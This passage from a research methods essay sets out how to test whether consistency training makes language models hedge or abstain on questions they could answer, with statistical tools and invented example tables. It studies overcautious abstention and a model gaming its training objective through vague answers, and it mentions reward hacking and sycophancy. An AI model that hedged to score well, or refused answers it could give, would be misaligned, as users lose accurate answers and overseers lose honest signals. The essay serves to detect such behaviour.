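The developer also needs to choose the checkpoints before looking at the results. Picking the one that hedges most out of ten checkpoints would exaggerate the effect, because some of the difference would be due to chance. Keeping only the checkpoint with the best validation score can hide a late collapse, so an evaluation of the training method should also include later checkpoints.

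The control arm needs checkpoints at the same steps as the consistency-training arm, because timing alone cannot show what caused a rise in hedging. The rise might coincide with a change in the learning rate, for example.

### Interpolating between two checkpoints

When a developer has only the first and last checkpoints, it is still possible to construct models between them. Two checkpoints of the same model have the same parameters with different values, so one can take a weighted average of each pair. *EpiCaR* (2026) gives the formula for a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version:

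θ_merged = (1 − λ) θ_pretrained + λ θ_tuned

Here θ stands for all of a model's parameters, and λ is the weight on the tuned model. Setting λ = 0 gives the pretrained model, and λ = 1 gives the tuned one. If a parameter is 0.40 before tuning and 0.48 after, its value at λ = 0.25 is 0.42. The developer only has to take a weighted average of the parameters, with no further training.

Hu and colleagues (2025), whose work *EpiCaR* summarizes, proposed this as a remedy for the overconfidence that instruction tuning causes. They found that some intermediate models were more accurate than either original and recovered much of the lost calibration. A developer can therefore reduce overconfidence from tuning by moving partway back towards the earlier checkpoint.

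The same interpolation technique might show whether hedging grows gradually as a model moves from its pre-consistency checkpoint to its final version. This use is a proposal, since Hu and colleagues used interpolation to improve calibration, not to trace hedges. The developer would replace the pretrained model in the formula with the pre-consistency checkpoint, and the tuned model with the final version. Starting from the pretrained model would also include the effects of instruction tuning and every other training stage.

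The developer would then build models at λ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, put the same questions to each, and record how often each one hedges. Sampling several answers per question would be best, because recording only the most likely answer can make a gradual change look abrupt. In the invented example below, the log-odds of hedging on one question rise in equal steps from −4 to 4.

| λ | Log-odds of a hedge | Share of sampled answers that hedge | Most likely kind of answer |
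|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | Firm |
| 0.25 | −2 | 12% | Firm |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | Tie |
| 0.75 | 2 | 88% | Hedged |
| 1 | 4 | 98% | Hedged |

The sampled answers show that the model's tendency to hedge was already growing at λ = 0.25, although its most likely answer didn't switch from firm to hedged until around the midpoint.

The developer would learn more by separating base-confident questions from the rest. If hedging increased first on questions where the base model was unsure, and on base-confident ones only near λ = 1, a smaller update might keep most of the useful hedges and avoid many of the unneeded ones. If hedging increased on both groups together from the start, the update would seem to make the model hedge more in general. Hedging might also stay flat and then jump on all questions at once, in which case no intermediate λ would be much of a compromise.

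Interpolation follows a straight line between two sets of parameters, but training usually takes a more winding route, so a rise in hedging at λ = 0.5 doesn't mean that hedging began halfway through the run. Some interpolated models may also work badly, and their vague or incomplete answers could be mistaken for hedges. The developer should check that accuracy on easy questions doesn't drop at any value of λ, and use saved checkpoints, where they exist, to determine when hedging began.

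## Measuring the change question by question

The comparison needs four models: the pretrained base model, the pre-consistency checkpoint and two models trained from that checkpoint. One of these two goes through consistency training, and the other is the control arm, which trains on the same data without the consistency reward. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the questions and the confidence threshold before looking at any results.
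2. Sample short answers from the base model and sort the questions by its semantic confidence.
3. Put the questions to the pre-consistency checkpoint and the consistency-trained model with identical prompts, and grade the answers for hedges without knowing which model wrote them.
4. Pair the two models' results question by question.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the control arm, and subtract its change from the change under consistency training.

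The procedure as a whole is a proposal, but researchers have already used most of its parts, mainly to study abstention.

### Known and unknown questions in abstention research

To find out whether training a model to say "I don't know" had made it too cautious, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, compared models with their earlier versions on the same questions. They graded every answer as correct, wrong or "I don't know", which gives nine combinations:

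| | Correct before | Wrong before | "I don't know" before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong after | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| "I don't know" after | 7 | 8 | 9 |

If N₇ is the number of questions in cell 7, and so on, their over-conservativeness score is:

over-conservativeness = N₇ / (N₁ + N₄ + N₇)

Over-conservativeness is the share of previously correct answers that the model has replaced with "I don't know". Suppose a model used to answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. After training, it gets 510 of those right and 30 wrong, and declines 60. Its over-conservativeness is 60/600, or 10%. If it also declines 240 of the 400 questions it used to get wrong, and still gets the rest wrong, its prudence score is 240/400, or 60%.

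Yang and colleagues used several methods to train the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to abstain. For the version with the best overall score, they sampled ten answers to each training question and replaced the wrong ones with "I don't know". On new questions from the same trivia dataset, its prudence was 68% and its over-conservativeness 16%. On questions people typed into Google, prudence was similar, at 65%, but over-conservativeness rose to 24%. A test that uses only questions like those in the training data can therefore understate how many good answers a model has lost.

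Later studies often keep only the split between questions the initial model got right ("known") and wrong ("unknown"). *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* uses this split to calculate an F1 score for abstention, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In the example above, 240 of the model's 300 abstentions are on unknown questions, a precision of 80%. It abstains on 240 of the 400 unknown questions, a recall of 60%, so the F1 score is 0.69. A single score makes it easy to rank training methods, but a gain in useful abstentions can hide a loss of good answers, so it is better to report the two rates separately.

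The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) lists the over-conservativeness score among the standard measures of abstention. A simpler measure, the over-abstention rate in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), is the share of answerable questions on which a model abstains. It requires no earlier model, but it includes abstentions that predate training and abstentions on questions the model could never answer.

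All of these scores require labels showing which questions have correct answers, or at least which are answerable. Without those labels, the base model's confidence is used instead, so "known" means only that the base model was confident.

Even with an answer key, sorting questions by correctness produces some errors. An, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Purging the Gray Zone* that a model can get a question right by luck or wrong because it used the wrong format. They describe a stricter method that samples ten answers and keeps a question only if all ten are right or all ten are wrong. Their own method trains a simple classifier on the model's internal states to predict whether it will answer correctly, then keeps the quarter of the questions on which the classifier is most certain. When they trained Llama 3 8B to abstain using these questions, its combined score for answering and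 abstaining on trivia was 77.1, compared with 74.4 without the filter. They filtered training data, but leaving out borderline questions could also make a hedging test clearer.

### Choosing and sorting the questions

Short factual questions suit the test best because base models are usually well calibrated on them. A reasonable rule might be to call a question base-confident if semantic confidence is above 80% and base-unsure if it is below 50%, and to leave out those in between. Fixing the thresholds in advance matters more than their exact values, because a researcher who tries several can choose the one that gives the most striking result. Published thresholds vary widely. In one of their training methods, Yang and colleagues counted a question as known if just one of ten sampled answers was right.

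A base-confident question should stay in the set only if the base model's most common answer also matches the pre-consistency checkpoint's, or if the checkpoint abstains. Dropping questions on which the checkpoint abstains would understate how much the model hedged before consistency training.

Leaked test questions can distort the results at two stages of training. If the questions appear in the consistency training data, the model has been trained to give consistent answers to those exact questions and may respond differently to new ones. If a question and its answer appear word for word in the pretraining text, the base model may repeat that answer in every sample but give varying answers when the question is reworded. Researchers can search the consistency training data for the test questions, write new questions about old facts, and check that the base model also answers consistently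 when they reword a question.

Questions that no model in the comparison could answer are a useful addition, because a model should hedge on all of them. Yang and colleagues wrote 1,000 such questions about scientific papers published in 2023, after their model's training data ended. If the grader finds few hedges on questions like these, either the model is answering without hedging or the grader is missing its hedges.

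### Why confidence needs a second measurement

Selecting questions because the base model answered them consistently in a small sample overstates its confidence in them. If the model gives an answer 85% of the time, that answer appears in all ten samples with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. A researcher who keeps only unanimous questions will keep about a fifth of such questions and record the model's confidence in them as 100%. In new samples, the answer's share will tend to fall back towards 85% through regression to the mean, even though the model has not changed.

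For example, suppose a dataset has 500 questions on which the model gives its top answer 99% of the time and 500 on which it does so 85% of the time. About 452 of the first kind and 98 of the second will produce ten identical answers. The model's confidence on these 550 questions will appear to be 100%, but the true average is 96.5%.

Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, showed how easily this can create a false result. They asked 13 students to rate the attractiveness of 280 faces, then rate them again 30 minutes later. A computer assigned each face an invented group rating but never showed it to the students. Because the scale was bounded, faces with high first ratings were more likely to get a lower group rating, and those with low first ratings a higher one. A standard analysis still found that the students had moved towards the group's opinion (p <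 0.001). The effect disappeared when Yu and Chen compared faces with matching first ratings.

For the base model, the remedy is to sort the questions with one set of samples and measure their confidence again with another. Requiring ten identical answers in both sets cuts the chance of keeping a question with a true share of 85% from 20% to 4%. But the second set is then also used to select questions, so the confidence reported for the final group should come from a third set. Clinical researchers face a similar problem when patients join a trial during a flare of pain that would have eased anyway, so *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* suggests assessing patients several times before treatment.

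Taking more samples per question also helps. A question with a true share of 70% has a 15% chance of exceeding the 80% threshold with ten samples, but only a 4% chance with 50.

Sorting errors also make the two groups of questions look more alike. Suppose consistency training doesn't change the hedging rate on questions the base model is truly confident about, but raises it by 18 points on those it is truly unsure about. If a fifth of the questions in each group belong in the other, the measured rise will be 3.6 points in the confident group and 14.4 points in the unsure group.

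The pre-consistency checkpoint can cause the same problem, because a hedge only counts as new if the checkpoint gave a firm answer to that question. Suppose a model hedges at random 10% of the time on each of 1,000 questions. On a first pass, it will give about 900 firm answers, and on a second pass it will hedge on about 90 of those questions. These look like new hedges, even though no training has taken place. About 90 other questions will change from a hedge to a firm answer, so the net change is about zero. Researchers should always count changes in both directions, and they can estimate how much change to expect from chance by comparing the checkpoint with itself on fresh samples.

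### Using identical prompts

If only the trained model gets a slightly different prompt, hedges caused by the prompt can look like an effect of training. Yang and colleagues added an instruction saying that it was appropriate for the model to apologize and say it could not answer if it didn't know. Without any training, the Llama 2 model then declined 12.5% of the trivia questions it had answered correctly under the ordinary prompt, and its accuracy fell from 73.7% to 64.7%. Ling and colleagues found that an "Unknown" option can have a similar effect.

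The effect was smaller on 1,000 questions that the model was very likely to know, where the same instruction led it to decline 1.5% of them. A difference in prompts can therefore affect base-confident and base-unsure questions by different amounts, and might make indiscriminate hedging look selective.

Even with identical wording, a comparison is unfair if the format suits only one model. One method that Africa and Mani tested checks whether a model's ordinary answer agrees with its answer in step-by-step or structured data formats. A model trained on all of these formats may handle structured data better than its earlier checkpoint, and a grader could mistake the checkpoint's broken replies for abstentions. Researchers can avoid this by first testing each format on very easy questions and dropping any format that one of the models often fails to complete. They should then report hedging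 separately for each remaining format. If hedging rises in only one, the model may have learned a habit tied to that format.

The base model can have a different prompt, with worked examples, because this step measures only its answers and not its hedges.

### Grading hedges

The grader should place each reply in one of four categories: firm answer, hedged answer, abstention, or incomplete reply. Separating abstentions from milder hedges avoids an error in some existing grading prompts. The prompt in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) is used to score how decisive an answer is from 0 to 1, but it assigns a 1 to any reply that doesn't attempt the question. A model that went from "probably the Danube" to "I don't know" would therefore appear to have become more decisive.

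Searching for set phrases takes little compute but is unreliable. *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (2024) tested this method on 934 human-labeled replies and found a false-positive rate of 13.1%. Adding a length rule to catch replies that start by declining but then answer reduced the rate to 8.8%. On base-confident questions, where real hedges are rare, even the lower rate would be a serious problem. If a model hedges in 3% of its replies and the grader wrongly flags 13.1% of the rest, the measured rate is 3% + 0.131 × 97%, or about 16%.

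Language models are much better at finding hedges than at judging how strong they are. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) used a language model to extract hedging phrases and checked 300 of its results by hand. The model found every hedge, and 97% of the phrases it flagged were hedges. The prompt used to produce the replies asked for at most one hedge per sentence, so ordinary replies may be harder to grade.

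Liu and Cohan asked eight models to score the decisiveness of 800 texts, and the correlation with average human ratings ranged from only 0.51 to 0.68. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5's correlation was 0.55, while GPT-4o's was 0.64. The best model did well when its scores were averaged over many sentences. For instance, its mean score for sentences with "probably" was 0.68, close to people's median estimate of 0.70 for the probability the word conveys. The safest main measure is therefore whether a reply contains a hedge, with average strength as a secondary measure.

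Hedging phrases don't have fixed meanings for models either. Liu and Cohan calculated each model's usual confidence when it used a given phrase, then used that figure to predict its confidence in other answers. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from a different one. A scale built on trivia questions to convert "I think" into a percentage may not work on science questions.

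Some hedges express politeness instead of doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example "You might have misunderstood this paragraph", which a tactful speaker could say even when certain. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (Paige, Soubki and colleagues, 2024) lists other uses, such as inviting a partner to contribute or showing that a word fits only loosely. Even careful human labelers can miss such distinctions. Paige and colleagues had people label the hedges in 63 spoken retellings of Roadrunner cartoons, then used a language model to help improve those labels and find ambiguous cases.

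A workable rule is to count a hedge only if it should make a reader less confident in the answer. "Good question! I'd say it's the Danube, and I'm sure of it" is firm, while "It's probably the Danube" is hedged. Graders need examples of both because training can change a model's tone as well as its confidence. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of the checkpoint's firm answers but 8% of a more polite trained model's, it could report a rise of almost 6 points even if the trained model expresses no more doubt than the checkpoint. To detect this, people should label a random sample of replies from each model and compare the grader's error rates.

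A blinded grader sees the question and reply but not the model's name or whether the question is base-confident. The replies from all the models should be in random order, particularly if the grader scores several at once, since one reply may influence the score of the next. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared scoring texts one at a time with scoring 20 in a single prompt before choosing a method. The study also needed a new judge because the model earlier researchers had used was about to be retired. Saving every reply and grading them all at the end ensures the same judge grades every model.

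### What the control arm should contain

The right control depends on the training method. If consistency training adds a penalty to an ordinary loss, the control can keep that loss and drop the penalty, as Dragonevskiy's control did. If the training instead selects the most consistent of several answers and trains on it, the control can train on an unselected answer to the same prompt, much as Africa and Mani did in their test without scoring or selection.

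Reinforcement learning with agreement as the only reward is harder, because without the reward there is nothing to train on. One option is to shuffle the rewards among the answers to each question, so that the model receives the same rewards but they have no connection with agreement.

A third arm can show whether agreement matters or whether any selection would have the same effect. Africa and Mani also had a separate reward model choose the best answer, and this changed reward hacking, emergent misalignment and sycophancy in the same directions as consistency training did. If a similar arm produced as many new hedges as consistency training did, agreement would not be a good explanation for them.

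All the arms need to start from the same checkpoint, because the starting point can change the result. Africa and Mani found that consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 base models but lowered it by only 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions.

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher selects 1,000 base-confident and 1,000 base-unsure questions and obtains these invented results:

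| | Base-confident questions | Base-unsure questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges at the pre-consistency checkpoint | 3% | 30% |
| Hedges after control training | 6% | 33% |
| Hedges after consistency training | 15% | 42% |
| Rise in the control arm | 3 points | 3 points |
| Rise with consistency training | 12 points | 12 points |
| Rise attributable to the consistency reward | 9 points | 9 points |

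The control arm shows that 3 of the 12 points would have appeared without the consistency reward. With no control arm, the researcher would have attributed all 12 to the reward.

The equal rises suggest that the model is hedging indiscriminately. If it had learned to recognize its own errors, it should have added more hedges where it makes more errors. Suppose the checkpoint is wrong on 50 of the base-confident questions (5%) and 500 of the base-unsure ones (50%). If the 180 extra hedges were split in proportion to these errors, about 16 would be on base-confident questions and 164 on base-unsure ones, but there are 90 on each.

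However, the comparison depends on the scale. In the control arm, 94% of answers to base-confident questions are firm, compared with 67% for base-unsure questions, so the 9-point shift removes 9.6% of the firm answers in the first group and 13.4% in the second. This hints at some sensitivity to uncertainty, but far less than the tenfold difference in errors would justify. Relative to the control arm, though, hedging increases more on base-confident questions, where it is 2.5 times as common, than on base-unsure ones, where it is 1.3 times as common. A researcher should choose one scale in advance and report the raw percentages alongside it.

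### The paired table and McNemar's test

For the 1,000 base-confident questions, the changes in individual answers from the pre-consistency checkpoint might look like this:

| Before and after training | Consistency arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm, then firm | 840 | 932 |
| Firm, then hedged (new hedge) | 130 | 38 |
| Hedged, then firm | 10 | 8 |
| Hedged, then hedged | 20 | 22 |

Consistency training added 130 hedges and removed 10, a net increase of 120. The net increase in the control arm was 30. The difference of 90 matches the 9-point difference in the earlier table.

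To test whether that difference could be due to chance, the researcher pairs the two trained models' answers to the same questions:

| | Control model hedged | Control model firm |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency-trained model hedged | 40 | 110 |
| Consistency-trained model firm | 20 | 830 |

The two models behaved alike on 870 questions, which say nothing about which of them hedges more. McNemar's test uses only the other 130. If the reward had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to fall on either side, so about 65 should be hedges by the consistency-trained model alone. The actual number is 110. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which used the test to compare language models on the same items, gives this formula:

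χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the numbers of questions on which only one of the two models hedged, 110 and 20. Subtracting 1 corrects for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. The result is 89² / 130 = 60.9. A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If b and c add up to less than about 25, the usual choice is an exact calculation that treats each of these questions as a coin flip.

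Among the base-unsure questions, there might be 170 where only the consistency-trained model hedges and 80 where only the control model does. The difference is again 90, but the statistic falls to 89² / 250 = 31.7 because the models disagree on more questions.

McNemar's test shows whether the reward changed hedging within each group, but testing whether it changed both groups equally requires the uncertainty of each rise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference between two models on every question and calculating the standard error from those differences. Here each difference is 1, 0 or −1, and the standard error is 1.1 points for the base-confident questions and 1.6 for the base-unsure ones. Treating the two models' answers as unrelated would have given 1.4 and 2.2, so pairing makes the test more precise without requiring more data.

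The 95% confidence intervals are therefore about 7 to 11 points for the first group and 6 to 12 for the second. The difference between the two rises is zero, plus or minus 3.7 points. The data could not rule out a reward that raised one group 3 points more than the other, but they would rule out anything close to the 16 and 164 hedges expected if hedging followed the model's errors.

### Repeated answers, related questions and separate runs

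McNemar's test needs only one answer per question, but sampling several gives a better estimate of how often a model hedges. The researcher can use the share of hedged answers to each question in Miller's paired calculation. In an example where the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, Miller shows that sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third. Four answers cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. After a few answers per question, adding questions helps more than sampling more answers.

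Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In a similar example, always taking the most likely answer triples the minimum achievable variance, because every question is then scored as 0 or 1. It can also shift the average. For example, a model that hedges 40% of the time on every question would appear never to hedge.

If 1,000 questions cover 250 facts in four wordings each, a model that hedges on one wording will probably hedge on the others. McNemar's test would treat the 1,000 results as independent and overstate the certainty. Miller suggests calculating the standard error by groups of related questions instead. On one reading test with several questions per passage, this made the standard error three times as large.

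With several checkpoints and more than one control, a researcher could run dozens of paired tests, and some would look significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, instead fits a single statistical model that estimates an effect for each language model while allowing for some questions being harder than others. This gives the same answer as Miller's method when there are two language models, but with more than two, the researcher still has to correct for the number of comparisons.

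None of these calculations accounts for variation between training runs. A tiny p-value from one consistency-trained model and one control shows that those two models differ, but another random seed might produce a different result. Africa and Mani used five seeds for their models of up to 20 billion parameters, and the standard deviation of an effect was often larger than its average. The 9-point difference should therefore be measured in several pairs of runs. If five pairs gave differences of 9, 2, 14, −1 and 6 points, the average would be 6, but the differences would vary too much for that average to be significantly different from zero at the 5% level.

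## When a new hedge is evidence of a Goodhart effect

If a model hedges on a question that its base model answered confidently, consistency training may have taught it to be vague, or the model may have had good reason to become less sure. The case for a Goodhart effect rests on four premises:

1. The base model's confidence was warranted.
2. Consistency training gave no good reason to lower it.
3. The model can still produce the answer.
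4. The hedge arose because the objective rewarded it.

If all four premises hold, the model had good grounds for its answer and stopped giving it because a hedge scored better. Each premise is open to a serious objection.

### Counting the base model's errors

The base model may have been wrong on exactly the questions where the new hedges appear. Calibration can't rule this out for any single question, because it describes only averages. But it limits how many of the new hedges such errors could explain.

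Suppose a base model has a mean confidence of 95% on 1,000 base-confident questions. If it is calibrated on this set, about 950 of its answers are right and about 50 are wrong. After consistency training, the model gives 200 new hedges. Even if those hedges cover all 50 wrong answers, the other 150 must fall on questions that the base model got right. For N questions, a mean confidence of c and H new hedges, the general rule is:

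hedges on correct base answers ≥ H − (1 − c)N

The rule requires only that mean confidence match accuracy across the whole set, not that anyone know which answers are wrong. At least 150 of the 200 hedges must fall on correct answers, and about 190 would if the model hedged at random.

The number of errors will vary somewhat by chance. If errors on different questions are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 7. As many as 64 errors would not be surprising, which would lower the minimum to 136. Poor calibration would matter much more:

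| Base model's actual accuracy | Wrong base answers | Fewest hedges on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 150 |
| 90% | 100 | 100 |
| 85% | 150 | 50 |
| 80% | 200 | 0 |

All 200 hedges could fall on wrong answers only if the base model made at least four times as many errors as its confidence implied.

### Hedging on an answer that turns out to be right

A hedge on a correct answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Whether a hedge is appropriate depends on how likely the answer is to be right, not on whether it turns out to be right. A model that is 60% sure of each of 200 answers may be right to hedge on all of them, even though about 120 will be correct.

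A researcher can meet this objection by fixing, in advance, a probability below which hedging is appropriate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule that does this for abstentions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the threshold. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

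p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The average score for answering is above zero exactly when p is above t. With a threshold of 80%, a wrong answer loses 4 points. At p = 95%, answering scores 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75 points on average, so abstaining is a poor choice even when the answer would have been wrong. At p = 60%, answering loses a point on average, so the model should abstain. The threshold should be higher for milder hedges such as "probably the Danube", because they still give the reader an answer.

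The threshold also changes what the count can establish. During training, a model might learn to recognize a group of questions on which it is less reliable than the base model's confidence suggested. If its probability of being right is below t on each of K such questions, it should expect more than (1 − t)K errors among them. The whole set contains only about (1 − c)N errors, so K must be smaller than (1 − c)N / (1 − t). For the 1,000 questions above, this gives the following limits:

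| Threshold | Upper limit on appropriate new hedges |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100 |
| 75% | 200 |
| 80% | 250 |
| 90% | 500 |

At a threshold of 50%, at least 100 of the 200 new hedges are inappropriate. At 80%, all 200 could be appropriate, but only if they covered more than 40 of the base model's 50 errors. The counts alone can't rule that out, but checking a few answers can. If a researcher checks 50 of the 200 hedged questions and finds that the base model got 47 right, its accuracy on all 200 is probably between 84% and 98%, so hedging on the group as a whole was inappropriate at a threshold of 80%.

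The researcher has to apply the threshold, because models have their own. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that, without instructions about thresholds, Gemma 27B was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 38.6%. When the prompt stated a threshold, the model underweighted its confidence, so one extra point of confidence offset only about 0.66 points of threshold. Training could raise a model's own threshold without changing its confidence in any answer, and the model would then hedge more often without having lost any knowledge.

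### What consistency can teach a model

Consistency training can give a model a reason to doubt an answer even without an answer key, because a contradiction is evidence of an error. Resolving contradictions can also make a model more accurate. In one experiment in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, a 1-billion-parameter model repeatedly answered grade-school mathematics problems, using its current answers to other problems as examples in the prompt. In the best configuration, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds without any correct answers as labels. On separate problems, it rose from about 30% to 40%.

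Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found a related pattern in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They asked 15 models for the probabilities of stock-market events, and the models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91).

So consistency training can give a model a reason to change its answer, but the change should usually be to a better answer rather than a hedge. If comparing related answers showed that the Rhine was longer than the Danube, the model should answer "the Rhine". A hedge is right only if the comparison leaves the answer uncertain. The mathematics gains also started from an accuracy of about 25%, so they are weak evidence about questions a model already answered confidently.

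Making a model's answers agree with each other doesn't always make them more accurate. Dragonevskiy took a model's probabilities from before training and moved them to the nearest coherent values. Making claims consistent with their negations raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2%, but making two formats of the same question agree lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8%. The drop is compatible with the proof that such a correction always improves the Brier score, because accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a probability falls. The model was close to guessing in both cases, so the result may not hold for confident answers.

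A researcher can ask the base model the same related questions to check whether there was a contradiction for consistency training to expose. If its answers conflict, a new hedge may be right, but if they are consistent, the hedge needs some other justification.

### Two confident answers that cannot both be true

The hardest case for the test is a base model that is 95% sure of each of two incompatible claims. Suppose it answers "Lyon" in 95% of samples when asked for a composer's city of birth, and "Belgium" in 95% of samples when asked for the same composer's country of birth. Both questions are base-confident, but Lyon is in France, so at least one answer is wrong.

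The probabilities of two incompatible claims can add up to at most 1, or to less if both claims could be false. Here they add up to 1.90, so a trader could guarantee a profit of at least 0.90, or 0.45 per ticket.

The nearest coherent probabilities are 0.5 for each claim, and moving there improves the Brier score whatever the truth is:

| Truth | Average Brier score at 0.95 and 0.95 | Average Brier score at 0.5 and 0.5 |
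|---|---|---|
| One of the claims is true | 0.4525 | 0.25 |
| Both claims are false | 0.9025 | 0.25 |

With a threshold of 80%, the model should now hedge on both questions. A researcher who looked at each question separately would see two new hedges on questions where the base model was confident, and would wrongly suspect gaming.

A calibrated base model can't have many such pairs, because each one contains at least one wrong answer. About 50 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, so the model can have at most about 50 separate pairs, involving about 100 questions. Incompatible pairs could therefore justify at most about 100 of the 200 new hedges, and they would justify that many only if every wrong answer contradicted another of the model's confident answers.

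The limit is looser when one wrong answer conflicts with several right ones. Suppose a model holds three claims at 95%, and the first is incompatible with each of the other two. The nearest coherent probabilities are 35% for the first claim and 65% for the other two, so the model should hedge on all three. If the first claim instead conflicts with nine others held at 95%, it drops to 14%, while the nine fall only to 86% and need no hedge. Overlapping conflicts can therefore justify more than 100 hedges, so searching for actual conflicts is safer than relying on the limit alone.

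Conflicts as severe as the one about the composer may also be rare. In Andrews and Sarkar's forecasts, the average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for the most coherent model to 0.199 for the least coherent, compared with 0.45 in the composer example. They also found that adding questions that linked two stocks increased incoherence, so a researcher who tests only a few related questions could miss some conflicts.

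### Whether the model can still answer

A researcher can test whether a hedging model still has an answer by telling it to always give its best answer and sampling it repeatedly. If 19 of 20 forced answers about the two rivers name the Danube, the model can still produce the answer that its hedge left out.

In Moon, training made a model abstain but left its underlying answers intact. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to answer only when its estimated probability of being right exceeded a threshold stated in the prompt. At a 75% threshold, the trained model wrongly declined 94% to 95% of the questions that the original model answered correctly with an estimated probability above 75%. Yet when the prompt told it never to abstain, its accuracy was 1.5 points higher than the original model's. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions it answered from 1% to at least 93%. The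 training data included prompts that forbade abstention, which may have helped preserve the model's answers, so ordinary consistency training might not preserve them.

However, a forced answer may only be a guess. Before this fine-tuning, OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions when the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply and set a threshold of 50%. When Moon told it never to abstain, only 32% of its answers to those 483 questions were correct, so most of the abstentions had replaced wrong answers. Ling and colleagues do not claim that every abstention hides an answer the model could recover.

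The relevant evidence is therefore how strongly the forced answers agree and whether they match those from the pre-consistency checkpoint. If the checkpoint named the Danube in 19 of 20 forced answers and the trained model does so in only 11, the hedge accurately reflects the trained model's uncertainty. The training could still be at fault, because a penalty on incoherence can push a model's probabilities towards 0.5. In that case, the objective has damaged the model's confidence instead of teaching it to withhold an answer.

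### Whether the reward caused the hedge

A control arm can show that hedging increased more with the consistency reward than without it. But the two arms may also differ in other ways, and a third arm can help separate the causes.

Dragonevskiy's repaired training method added two things to an ordinary factual loss: a penalty on incoherence and an anchor to correct answers. A later run with only the anchor showed what each had contributed:

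| Training | Median incoherence on negations | Average profit from conflicting formats |
|---|---|---|
| Factual loss only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Factual loss and anchor | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Factual loss, anchor and incoherence penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The anchor alone more than halved the figure for negations, so a reader who compared only the first and last rows would wrongly credit the penalty with the entire fall. Only the penalty reduced conflicts between formats. The same design would work for hedging, with the number of new hedges as the outcome.

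Without further training, a researcher can also compare the rewards that hedged and firm answers to the same question received early in the run. If hedged answers didn't score higher, the objective didn't directly favor them. If they did, the researcher can train another model with a rule that no longer counts two vague answers as agreement. Hedges should become much rarer if the original rule caused them.

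A reward can encourage justified doubt, so a hedge isn't necessarily bad just because the reward caused it. Whether the hedge is justified depends on how likely the answer is to be right.

### Other explanations for a new hedge

A new hedge may mean that the model has corrected a misconception. Kalai and colleagues note that later training reduces some of the common misconceptions that base models repeat. Suppose a base model confidently answers that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the trained model answers "that's doubtful". If training corrected the myth, the model's forced yes-or-no answer should shift towards "no", and its answers to related questions about what astronauts can see should shift too. If the model learned only to hedge, its forced answer should still be "yes". Keeping only questions on which the pre-consistency checkpoint agrees with the base model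 removes the myths that earlier training already corrected.

#### Forgotten knowledge

The model may also have forgotten the answer, or lost access to it. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on two sets of invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on new ones. When the new answers resembled those in only one of the original sets, the model's recall of the other set collapsed. Recall then partly recovered before slowly declining, although the model never saw those facts again. The fine-tuning had shifted the model's representations of the old facts in a common direction, which made the facts inaccessible without erasing them.

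Requiring a model to answer without hedging can show whether it has forgotten the old answer or is gaming the consistency training. If it has only learned to hedge, it should still give the old answer nearly every time, but if it has lost access to that answer, it should give wrong or inconsistent ones.

If the answer seems lost, a different prompt or brief retraining on a few old facts can show whether it is hidden or erased. Palit and colleagues cite earlier studies in which each method restored lost abilities. The researcher should test facts left out of the retraining. They should also sample the forced answers before retraining, because retraining on firm answers could also remove a hedging habit.

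#### Ambiguous questions

Some questions are more ambiguous than the base model's answers suggest. A base model may answer "England" in 95% of samples when asked which country Cambridge is in, because "Cambridge" most often means the English city in its training text. A trained model that answers "it depends which Cambridge you mean" has improved. It should no longer hedge if the researcher asks about Cambridge, Massachusetts.

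A justified hedge about ambiguity should identify at least two reasonable readings of the question that lead to different answers. "It depends on how you measure a river" doesn't meet this standard, because the method of measurement doesn't change the answer. The hedge is also unjustified if the model keeps using it after the researcher specifies the method.

#### Hedging copied from the model's own text

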